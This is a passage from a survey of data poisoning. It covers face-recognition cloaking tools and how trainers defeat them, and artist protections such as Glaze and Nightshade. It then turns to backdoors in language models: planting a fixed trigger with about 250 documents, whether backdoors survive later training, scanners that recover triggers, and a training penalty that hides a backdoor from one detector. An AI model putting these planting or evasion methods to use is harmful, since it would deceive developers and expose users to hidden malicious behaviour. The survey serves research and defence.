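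The trainer also has better information than users do. Fawkes and LowKey have to be public to be useful to ordinary people, so a trainer can run them on any picture and study the results. Users normally can't inspect the trainer's model and may never find out whether their protection worked. Dynamic poisoning would require feedback of this kind from the model. Even with it, a user could change only future pictures, and the trainer could keep using the old ones.

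### Tests on 530 celebrities

To test the argument, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub, a dataset with over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity stood in for the user. The researchers altered 70% of that person's pictures, roughly 65 on average, to represent the ones the user had posted, and left the rest unaltered for testing. They averaged each experiment over 20 trials with different users.

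The tests covered LowKey and two versions of Fawkes, the original from July 2020 and a major update from April 2021. The table shows which tools substantially raised the error rate for each extractor.

| Feature extractor | Original Fawkes | Updated Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Celeb1M | No | Yes | Yes |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | No | Yes | Yes |
| MagFace | No | No | Yes |
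| Fine-tuned CLIP | No | No | No |
| WebFace, retrained on altered pictures | No | No | No |

On the ordinary WebFace extractor, the error rate was 55% to 77% for protected users, depending on the tool, and 8% for unprotected users. The original Fawkes computed its cloaks with this extractor and failed on all the others. The updated version computed its cloaks with Celeb1M and reached a 100% error rate against it.

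But the update didn't protect people who had already used the original cloak. When half of a user's pictures had the old cloak and half had the new one, the recognition system's error rate on Celeb1M was only 6%. The system needs just one stored picture that resembles the new photograph, and the pictures with the old cloak still resembled it.

Unaltered pictures cause the same problem. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered picture among those a user posted could greatly reduce the protection. Shan and colleagues had reported over 80% protection even with half the pictures unaltered, but only with a second, fake identity. That approach doesn't help people whose unaltered pictures went online years ago, because a trainer can use pictures from before the first protection tools came out.

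### Training on the public tool's output

The last row of the table shows what a trainer can do without waiting. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the public tools on the pictures of 265 celebrities, half of the dataset. They then trained the WebFace extractor for another 500 steps on the original and altered pictures, all labeled with the correct names. This teaches the extractor to represent a person's clean and altered photographs similarly.

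The error rate for protected users fell to that of the average user, even though none of them were among the 265. The retrained extractor also resisted the tools on a second dataset, PubFig, without training on any of its pictures. This simple form of robust training is much easier than making a network resist every possible small change, because the users can no longer alter the changes they made.

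Something similar could happen by accident. Many people have both altered and unaltered pictures online, perhaps because a friend posted the unaltered ones, and a trainer who collects both will teach the extractor to ignore the alteration.

A trainer can also detect the altered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small network on clean and altered pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. It correctly classified 99.8% of pictures as clean or altered for LowKey and for Fawkes at its strongest setting, and 99.1% for Fawkes at its weakest.

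This result is evidence against the idea that variation hides a poison. Fawkes makes a different cloak for every photograph, but the cloaks evidently have enough in common for a network to recognize them on people it has never seen. The screens in the earlier cases had to find the poison without examples of it. Here the trainer can use Fawkes's fixed, public method to make thousands of labelled examples, and so can detect the attack without relying on a repeated pattern of pixels.

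The detectors also worked to some extent on pictures from a tool they weren't trained on. One trained only on Fawkes pictures caught 99.8% of LowKey's, while one trained only on LowKey pictures caught 43.9% of Fawkes's and wrongly flagged almost no clean ones. The difference may be because LowKey's alterations are more conspicuous.

These tests used equal numbers of clean and altered pictures, which is unrealistic. If only one scraped picture in 1,000 is altered, a detector that misclassifies 0.2% of each kind will flag about two clean pictures for every altered one. But a false alarm does the trainer little harm, since it only means discarding one clean picture. Detection carries a further risk for the user. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that the police might take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

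### Why MagFace and CLIP resisted

Fawkes and LowKey can only compute a change for available extractors, so they depend on other extractors responding to it in the same way. This often works because networks trained on similar pictures for the same task tend to use similar features. A new loss function, architecture or training set can make the features less similar.

MagFace came out in March 2021, eight months after the original Fawkes. It uses the same kind of network and the same training pictures as Celeb1M, but a different loss function. The updated Fawkes caused Celeb1M to make errors on every photograph but failed on MagFace, so apparently even a modest change in training was enough to defeat it.

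CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, the same month as LowKey, is much more unusual. OpenAI trained it to match pictures with captions, and it copes well with many kinds of image distortion. Before any further training, it recognized 83% of unaltered FaceScrub pictures, and its error rate on LowKey users was 29%. Training it on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then used a recent technique that averages the parameters of the two versions:

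final parameters = 0.6 × face-trained parameters + 0.4 × original parameters

The combined model recognized 92% of unaltered pictures, and LowKey raised its error rate only to 16%. The model was slightly less accurate than the best face-recognition models, but a trainer can avoid this loss of accuracy by running MagFace first and using CLIP only when MagFace finds no close match.

CLIP isn't immune to all such alterations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think someone could build a tool that fools CLIP and all the other extractors they tested. But the tool would protect only new pictures, and a later model might defeat it.

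The face experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of time than they seem. The original Fawkes also failed on extractors older than itself, and its update came out a month after MagFace. Fawkes failed to work on other models, whether or not they were newer. LowKey is a better example, since it worked on every purpose-built face extractor in the test and failed only on a new kind of model.

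Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly, using ordinary photographs. They altered the pictures to fool four networks from 2015 and showed them to later networks. The alterations cut accuracy from 76% to 8% for a December 2015 network, but only from 83% to 57% for an October 2020 network. The alterations' effect didn't decline steadily, and a loss of 26 points is still large. The results suggest that an alteration becomes less effective as models improve, although the researchers altered the pictures that the networks had to classify, not their training data.

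### Glaze, Nightshade and LightShed

Artists face a similar problem with image generators, which can imitate a living artist's style after training on their work. The Chicago laboratory that made Fawkes released Glaze in March 2023. TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats* reports that Glaze developed from the technology used against facial recognition.

*Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) describes how Glaze works. Glaze chooses a style different from the artist's, makes a version of the artwork in that style, and then computes a small change to the original that moves its representation towards that of the restyled version. The artwork looks almost the same to a person, but a generator that trains on it should learn the wrong style, much as a face-recognition model learns the wrong features for Alice.

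Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is meant to damage the generator itself. *GLEAN* (2024) explains that a Nightshade picture seems to match its caption, but its representation is far from what the caption describes. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures might draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. *Nightshade* (2023) presents the tool mainly as a deterrent to companies that ignore requests not to scrape, and reports that a small number of samples is enough to damage a generator.

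*Nightshade* also answers the objection that trainers will detect the poison. If a company finds the altered pictures and throws them out, it doesn't train on them, which is what the artists wanted. This is a good answer to anomaly screening, but it doesn't work against a company that can remove the alteration and train on the picture.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a tool that does this. Like the adaptive trainer in the face experiments, they used the public tools to make examples of altered pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the steps:

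1. Train an autoencoder to suppress the content of a picture and reconstruct only the alteration, δ̂.
2. Compute the entropy of δ̂, which measures how varied its values are. If it exceeds a threshold, treat the picture as altered.
3. Subtract the reconstruction, so that the cleaned picture is *x* − δ̂.

LightShed identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and had no false alarms on clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that it effectively removed the alterations and that a single model could recognize pictures from several tools. The 99.98% figure measures only detection, not whether a generator can learn an artist's style from the cleaned pictures, which may depend on the style.

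In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested IMPRESS, an earlier method for removing Glaze's perturbations. They found that it had little effect for artists who weren't already well represented in the generator's original training data. Famous historical painters are a poor test of such methods because the generator can already imitate their styles.

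Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr then proposed "noisy upscaling", which adds a lot of random noise to a picture and uses a generator to fill in the lost detail. The Glaze team confirmed that this significantly weakened the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. They added that it destroyed part of the artwork, especially in faces and textured pictures, and that flat, smooth styles such as cartoons were more vulnerable to the attack. They released version 2.1 in response. *GLEAN* later reported promising results for a remover trained on that version.

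The Glaze team also disagreed with Hönig and colleagues about whether imperfect tools are worth releasing. The team compared Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them, and said that artists would "re-glaze their images as needed". The comparison is only partly right, because an antivirus update also protects files that were already on the computer, while a new version of Glaze can protect the copy on the artist's website but not copies that companies have already scraped.

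Still, I wouldn't dismiss the reply, because imitation harms artists now, and a tool that delays it for a year or two might preserve some of their income.

Artists change their styles and make new work, whereas a face stays much the same. A company that wants to imitate an artist's current work needs recent pictures, which may have the latest protection.

In 2026, people removing protections seem to have the advantage over those developing them. The Glaze website still offers version 2.2, whose only announced improvement is support for newer graphics cards. The last update it describes as resisting an attack is version 2.1. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models can remove many protections without training on altered pictures. In one comparison, such a model did better than a specialized remover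 guided by clean reference pictures.

People still make and use these tools. According to LightShed's website, Glaze and Nightshade have over 8.8 million combined downloads. LightShed's developers say they want to help artists build stronger protection, and they share their code only on request, for research. Newer tools include Silverer, from Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, which alters personal pictures to prevent their use in deepfakes. According to *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* (SoylentNews, 2026), the legal position of people who poison data is unclear, and computer-misuse laws might apply to them in the US or UK.

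### Two separate weaknesses

These tools have two separate weaknesses. Their alterations are recognizable, which LightShed and the face detector exploit. Users also can't revise the alterations after a trainer has copied the picture, so the trainer can wait for a better model.

Toolmakers may be able to make their alterations less predictable. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* concludes that existing alterations are fairly regular and occupy only a small part of the space of possible changes, and it proposes more irregular ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest giving each user a secret source of randomness, so that a trainer who studies the public tool learns nothing useful about any particular user's pictures. Nobody had built such a tool when they wrote, but it isn't obviously impossible.

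If a tool's alterations were indistinguishable from ordinary camera noise, a trainer could still store the pictures, wait for an extractor that happens to ignore the alterations, and run it on all of them. The fine-tuned CLIP model resisted LowKey in this way, without detecting any altered pictures or training on them. So a static poison can fail because it can't be changed after publication, even if it has no fixed pattern and passes every screen.

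How much this matters depends on how long the poison has to work. If a company trains a model once, deploys it soon afterwards and never uses the pictures again, the alteration only has to defeat the methods available at the time of training. That is enough for many of the attackers in the earlier cases. A backdoor in a traffic-sign model, for example, only has to work in that model, even if a network trained on the same data five years later might not respond to the sticker.

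The trainer still moves second in this case, because the pictures are published before training. A company that knows about a public tool can prepare for it, as the 500 extra training steps showed. Users could move second only by altering the finished system's input, for example by wearing specially patterned glasses in front of a camera. The company would then have to commit to a model first, and users could adapt to it.

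## A fixed trigger in 250 documents of a language model's training text

Developers of language models scrape the web much as face-recognition companies do, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to poison their models. Researchers used to measure this threat by the poisoning rate, the percentage of training text that is poisoned. One team in 2024, for example, poisoned 0.1% of its models' training text. Large models looked safer by this measure because they train on more text, so an attacker who needs to poison a fixed percentage has to publish far more.

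Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

### The experiment

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), and also trained separate models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, and trained three models for each combination.

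Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learns from these documents should write normally until the trigger appears, and then produce gibberish. This is static poisoning with a fixed trigger, and the researchers did not try to disguise it.

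The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. For example, if the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 on every size of model, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but its backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

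One plausible reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to weaken its link with gibberish. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may partly offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor in Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor makes the model switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

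It also held for fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the same three words followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted this formula to the results:

attack success = 0.86 × *n*^(−*q*), where *q* = 0.86^*β*

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. Many other formulas would fit the same data, so these figures are only a rough guide. When the researchers planted the language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, again with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

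The results cover models of up to 13 billion parameters and very simple behaviours. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated backdoor, such as one that makes an AI agent do something malicious in a particular situation, would need more poisoned data.

### Why 250 documents don't stand out

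All 250 documents contain the same trigger, so a spectral screen might seem like a good way to find them. But such a screen needs the poison to add enough variance in one direction. By the threshold used for BadNets, if *k* out of *n* documents are poisoned and *k* is a tiny share of *n*, the shift *v* in their representations becomes visible when

|*v*| > (*d* · *n*)^(1/4) / √*k*

where *d* is the number of dimensions and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. The table applies the threshold to 250 poisoned examples in three datasets. The two text rows are an illustration and not a measurement, since they assume 1,000 tokens per document and representations with 4,096 dimensions.

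| Dataset | Examples | Dimensions | Smallest visible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class of pictures, as in the BadNets example | 5,000 | 512 | 2.5 |
| Text for a 600-million-parameter model | 12 million | 4,096 | 30 |
| Text for a 13-billion-parameter model | 260 million | 4,096 | 64 |

In the last row, the trigger would have to shift the representations by about 64 noise standard deviations to produce a visible direction. If it shifted them by 10, as in the BadNets example, the attacker could plant about 10,000 documents before the direction became visible. Because the attack needs a nearly constant number of documents, it keeps working as the corpus grows, while the same 250 documents become harder to detect by statistical screening.

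A shift of 64 would also double a document's average squared distance from the centre of the data. In this simplified model, a much cruder filter that checks documents one at a time would detect such a document. The developer therefore wouldn't need a spectral screen once the shift was large enough for the screen to find the poison.

Real text is harder to screen than this calculation suggests. Documents differ widely in language, topic and format, and these differences produce strong directions unrelated to the trigger. The text also has no class labels, so the developer can't search one small class at a time. A clustering algorithm that splits the corpus in two will probably separate something like prose from computer code rather than isolate the 250 poisoned documents.

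The developer also needs a network that has learned the backdoor, and training the full model just to screen its data would be very expensive. Training a small model on a sample is cheaper, but may not work. A sample of 12 billion of the 260 billion tokens would contain only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor.

### Searching and filtering the text

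Because the trigger is a fixed string, a developer who knows it can use a simple text search to find every document that contains it, however few there are.

A developer who finds one poisoned document can use it to find the rest. Suppose an employee notices a page that suddenly turns into gibberish. The trigger must be somewhere before the gibberish, so the developer can search for other pages that contain the same strings and also turn into gibberish. A second such page would almost certainly identify the trigger, because the two pages would have little else in common. This search would fail if every document had a different random trigger. The defender also acts after the attacker, as Souly and colleagues point out.

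The hard part is finding the first copy. A string that occurs in 250 documents isn't suspicious in itself, because names, product codes and legal notices often do too. A search may also fail because the trigger isn't in the training data. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who optimized poisoned text so that a model learned to respond to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

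Removing duplicates wouldn't help much against the 250 documents. Each has its own opening and its own random tokens, so no two are copies. Near-duplicate filters usually compare short sequences of words or tokens to find documents that share most of their text. They would catch an attacker who posted the same page on 250 websites. But if the trigger is five tokens long and each document has 1,680 tokens (the average in the study), two poisoned documents contain about 3,350 different five-token sequences between them and share only about one, or 0.03%.

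A perplexity filter is more promising, at least against gibberish. No model can predict random tokens, so these documents should have very high perplexity. Souly and colleagues warn that this method can cause false alarms, because real data also contains many oddities. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 260 million documents, it would flag 260,000 clean ones, or more than 1,000 for every poisoned one. But the developer could delete every flagged document and lose only 0.1% of the text.

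The filter wouldn't have to find every poisoned document. Since 250 documents were enough and 100 weren't, removing 150 of the 250 might stop the attack, although an attacker who expected this could publish more.

This would work much less well against other backdoors. The poison for the language-switching attack is ordinary English followed by a German translation, and many genuine web pages also mix languages. In the fine-tuning attack, the only strange text is a three-word trigger in an otherwise fluent conversation. The gibberish attack was convenient because the researchers could measure it during pretraining, but it may be among the easiest to filter.

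Source checks can make it harder for an attacker to get the poison into the corpus. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) mentions two cheap methods of poisoning web data, "split-view" and "frontrunning". In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes a page after someone has listed its address in a public dataset, so later users download something different. A developer can prevent this by comparing each download with a checksum of the original page. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy. Delaying the copy until editors have had time to undo bad edits helps against this.

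Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus. That is over a thousand times the poisoning rate for their 13-billion-parameter model, so these checks would have to stop nearly all malicious edits. They also wouldn't catch pages that were poisoned from the start on the attacker's own website. A developer could accept only trusted sites, but would lose much of the web's text as training data.

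### Poisoned code without a trigger

Some poisons contain no fixed string that a developer could search for. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three detection methods on a dataset of programming task descriptions paired with Python code. The attacker replaces secure code with code that does the same job but has a security flaw, and leaves the description unchanged. A model trained on these pairs may then write insecure code for similar requests, which need no trigger.

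Spectral signatures and activation clustering both did badly. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 score (out of 1) was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for clustering. With one of the three models, only 3% of the examples that spectral signatures flagged in this data were poisoned, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. One version of clustering flagged about 61% of the examples in a clean dataset.

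The third screen was Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. The table shows its results on the training set of 1,200 examples.

| Poisoned examples | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 |
| 60 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| 120 | 73 | 47 | 62 |
| 240 | 149 | 91 | 38 |

Semgrep found about 60% of the poisoned programs at every poisoning rate. False alarms fell as poisoned programs replaced clean ones, perhaps because many had come from the secure versions of the same programs. At the lowest rate, Semgrep flagged 7% of clean examples. With the same error rates on a corpus of a million programs, 250 of them poisoned, Semgrep would raise about 70,000 false alarms and miss roughly 100 poisoned programs.

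These results fit the survey's claim in one respect, since the two screens that rely on a shared signal failed when there was no trigger to create one. However, the models and the dataset were small, so the screens might do better with richer representations. Semgrep did best because it checks for the harm itself, which doesn't have to follow a repeated pattern. This only works if the developer can recognize the harm, and no comparable tool exists for most kinds of text.

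### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Developers train a language model further after pretraining, and this might remove a backdoor nobody has found. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Then they often use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

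Results from 2024 were mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic models by fine-tuning them. The backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. Zhang and colleagues planted theirs during pretraining. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but one that disabled refusals mostly didn't.

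Souly and colleagues ran a small test of whether further training could remove the language-switching backdoor. They treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training of the same kind brought it close to zero on Pythia. The test favoured the defence because the new training directly opposed the planted behaviour. Developers do train models to refuse harmful requests, but they can't train against a behaviour they haven't thought of.

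Two studies reached opposite results on whether later training on clean data removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an attacker poisoned 2% of the refusal examples used in supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, but DPO on clean data deactivated it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors that survived clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. These models produced the malicious output on at most 0.06% of prompts without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoors.

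The stage at which the attacker plants the backdoor doesn't fully explain the difference, since the Pythia backdoor also came from pretraining data and didn't survive. The form of the poison matters too. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that a "demonstration-based" design produced a much weaker backdoor than a "declaration-based" one. Apparently, the first shows examples of the rule and the second states it outright.

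The backdoors that survived later training used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents for the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues, rather than 250. There is evidence that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, and that a backdoor planted with much more poison can survive realistic later training, but not that a backdoor planted with 250 documents can survive it.

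### Recovering the trigger from a finished model

If the backdoor does survive, the model itself may reveal the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that relies on models memorizing their poisoned training examples. It works as follows:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
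2. Look for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Add each candidate string to some ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from usual, and the model gives the string little weight when it processes the rest of the prompt.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates makes the model misbehave.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

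This is some of the best evidence for the survey's claim. The scanner works because the same string appears in many poisoned examples, so the model memorizes it and repeats it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues studied backdoors from fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a larger share of the data than 250 documents in 260 million. A model might not reproduce such rare documents often enough for the scanner to detect them.

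The scanner's first step also works poorly if the trigger is a topic rather than a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and even that text wouldn't have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use knowledge of the bad behaviour to recover such triggers from the model's internal workings. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

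A developer who knows what behaviour to look for can also test possible triggers one by one. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this on a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They added each of some 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

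However, Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger in the list of candidates. A defender wouldn't know to include it, and 24,000 tokens give about 14 trillion possible three-word triggers. Some of the real trigger's first-place rankings also mean little. In one model, 97% of the random candidates produced the bad behaviour too. The more sophisticated searches, which use gradients to construct a trigger, never found the real one, only strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

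Looking for a separate part of the network that handles the trigger may not work either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with language-switching triggers planted during pretraining. It compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads. In the BadNets model, by contrast, some neurons responded only to the sticker.

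*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. When the trigger is about to make the model write French, a test that identifies the language from the model's representations still gives English in most of the middle and later layers, so a defender looking there for early signs of French would find none.

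For small fine-tuned models, it may be possible to find the trigger from the parameters without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model with the trusted model it was fine-tuned from and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each score with those from several clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the word "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. Part of the trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. The method can't help if the poison was in the pretraining data, because the trusted model would also have the backdoor.

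An attacker who knows about the detection method can evade it without varying the trigger. Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while the score stayed low. The method failed on all eight models trained this way, although their backdoors still worked every time. The attacker has to control the training process to do this, so publishing documents is not enough. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it.

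## Models retrained on incoming data

The attackers in the last section had to publish their documents and hope that a developer would train on them. Many systems, however, keep training after release. A spam filter trains on recent spam, and a recommender trains on recent clicks. An attacker can then add poison in small batches and may see how the system responds before choosing the next one. This makes dynamic poisoning possible, but an attack can also run for months without being dynamic.

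### Moving a detector a little at a time

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector that learns what normal traffic in a large network looks like and flags anything that departs from it. The operator retrains it each week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out whatever the detector flagged. An attacker who plans to flood part of the network can prepare by sending a little junk traffic at first and slightly more after each retraining. Each increase is small enough to look normal to the retrained detector, which eventually accepts the flood too. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" attack.

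Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, analysed a simpler detector, for which the speed of the attack can be calculated. The detector stores the mean of *n* past points and accepts a new point if it lies within a distance *r* of that mean. It then adds the point to its data and updates the mean. The attacker wants the detector to accept a point 3*r* from the original mean, so they have to move the mean by 2*r*.

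The fastest way is to put every poisoned point at the very edge of the accepted region, always on the same side. If the detector keeps all its data, the first such point moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + 1), the second by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* points, the drift is

*r* · (1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)) ≤ *r* · ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

because the sum is at most the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* and *n* + *i*. Every poisoned point makes the dataset larger, so the next one counts for less.

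A detector that has to follow real changes in traffic will usually discard old data. Suppose each new point replaces one at the current mean. The number of points then stays at *n*, each poisoned point moves the mean by *r*/*n*, and the drift after *i* poisoned points is *r* · *i*/*n*. The table shows how many poisoned points the attacker needs when *n* is 1,000.

| Drift | All data kept | Old points replaced |
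|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2*r* | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3*r* | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5*r* | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The amount of data the attacker needs grows exponentially in the first case but only linearly in the second. Keeping all past data is therefore a fairly good defence, but a detector trained on years of data adapts very slowly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov likewise found that an attacker can subvert the basic method with a linear amount of data.

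This attack need not be dynamic. If no one else sends data, the attacker can calculate every point in advance and never look at the detector again. With replacement, the *k*th point goes at a distance of *r* · (1 + (*k* − 1)/*n*) from the original mean, so when *n* is 1,000, the 1,001st goes at 2*r*. The attacker must send the points in order, since the original detector would reject every point after the first.

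In practice other people send data too, and their points pull the mean back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the accepted points, while the rest scatter around the original mean. When the mean has drifted by *D*, a poisoned point moves it forward by *r*/*n*, and a clean one moves it back by *D*/*n* on average. The drift stops where the two balance:

*ν* · *r* = (1 − *ν*) · *D*, so *D* = *r* · *ν*/(1 − *ν*)

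An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by only about 0.05*r*, no matter how long the attack lasts. Moving it by 2*r* would take two thirds of the traffic.

This limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting the clean points. If the mean moves so far that the detector rejects them, they no longer pull the mean back, and the attacker gains control. An operator can guard against this by suspending retraining when the detector starts to reject unusually many ordinary inputs. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derive bounds for limited control over the traffic and for a limited rate of false alarms. They conclude that suitable constraints of this kind strictly limit what the attacker can gain, and their tests on recorded web traffic and real exploits agreed with the bounds.

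Rubinstein and colleagues instead repaired their detector by estimating normal traffic with methods that extreme values affect less. Poisoning had little effect on the repaired detector.

### Attackers who know the stream and attackers who watch it

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of attacker against classifiers that learn from a stream of data. A semi-online attacker cares only about the model at the end of the stream, for example because a company will deploy that version. A fully online attacker wants the model to do badly throughout the stream, for example to mislead a tool that predicts share prices every day.

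In this first version, both attackers know the entire clean stream in advance and can alter a fixed number of its examples. Their poisoning is therefore static, even though the learner changes with every example. They exploit the order of the data. An attack that ignored the order and one that only flipped labels both did less damage than the best attack that used the order.

The best examples to alter depend on the learning rate. If the rate is constant or falls slowly, later examples partly undo the effect of earlier ones, so the semi-online attacker alters examples near the end. The fully online attacker often prefers the beginning, because an early error worsens the learner's performance at every later step. If the rate falls quickly, both attackers alter examples at the start. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the fast schedule cut the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.0025 by the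 hundredth example, so later data could do little to reverse the attack's effect.

Learners whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable, and the semi-online attacker generally had the easier task. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that both results happened because the final model depends heavily on a few examples. They recommend methods that avoid this, such as averaging many recent versions of the model, but they did not test averaging.

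Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, then added filters and made the fully online attacker more realistic. This attacker sees only the data that have already arrived and can insert poison only at positions fixed in advance. Its poisoning is dynamic because it computes each poisoned example in response to the current model. The semi-online attacker still knows the whole clean stream and can insert poison anywhere.

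The learner in this study is a linear classifier. An example *x* with the label +1 pushes the weights in the direction of *x*, and one with the label −1 pushes them in the opposite direction. A filter fails if the examples it accepts let the attacker push the weights towards a harmful target.

A filter that only limits the length of *x* always allows this, because the attacker can choose a short vector in any direction. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. For instance, if each one removed a tenth of the model's remaining distance to the target, 44 would reduce that distance to less than 1% of the original, and 66 to less than 0.1%.

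The slab filter from the spam experiments, which uses only an example's position along the line joining the two class averages, does better. If the averages lie at 3 and −3 and the filter allows a deviation of 2, it accepts positive examples between 1 and 5 and negative ones between −5 and −1. All of these push the weights in the correct direction along the line, so no number of them can reverse the classifier. With an allowed deviation of 4, the filter would accept a positive example at −1, which the attacker could use to push the weights in the wrong direction.

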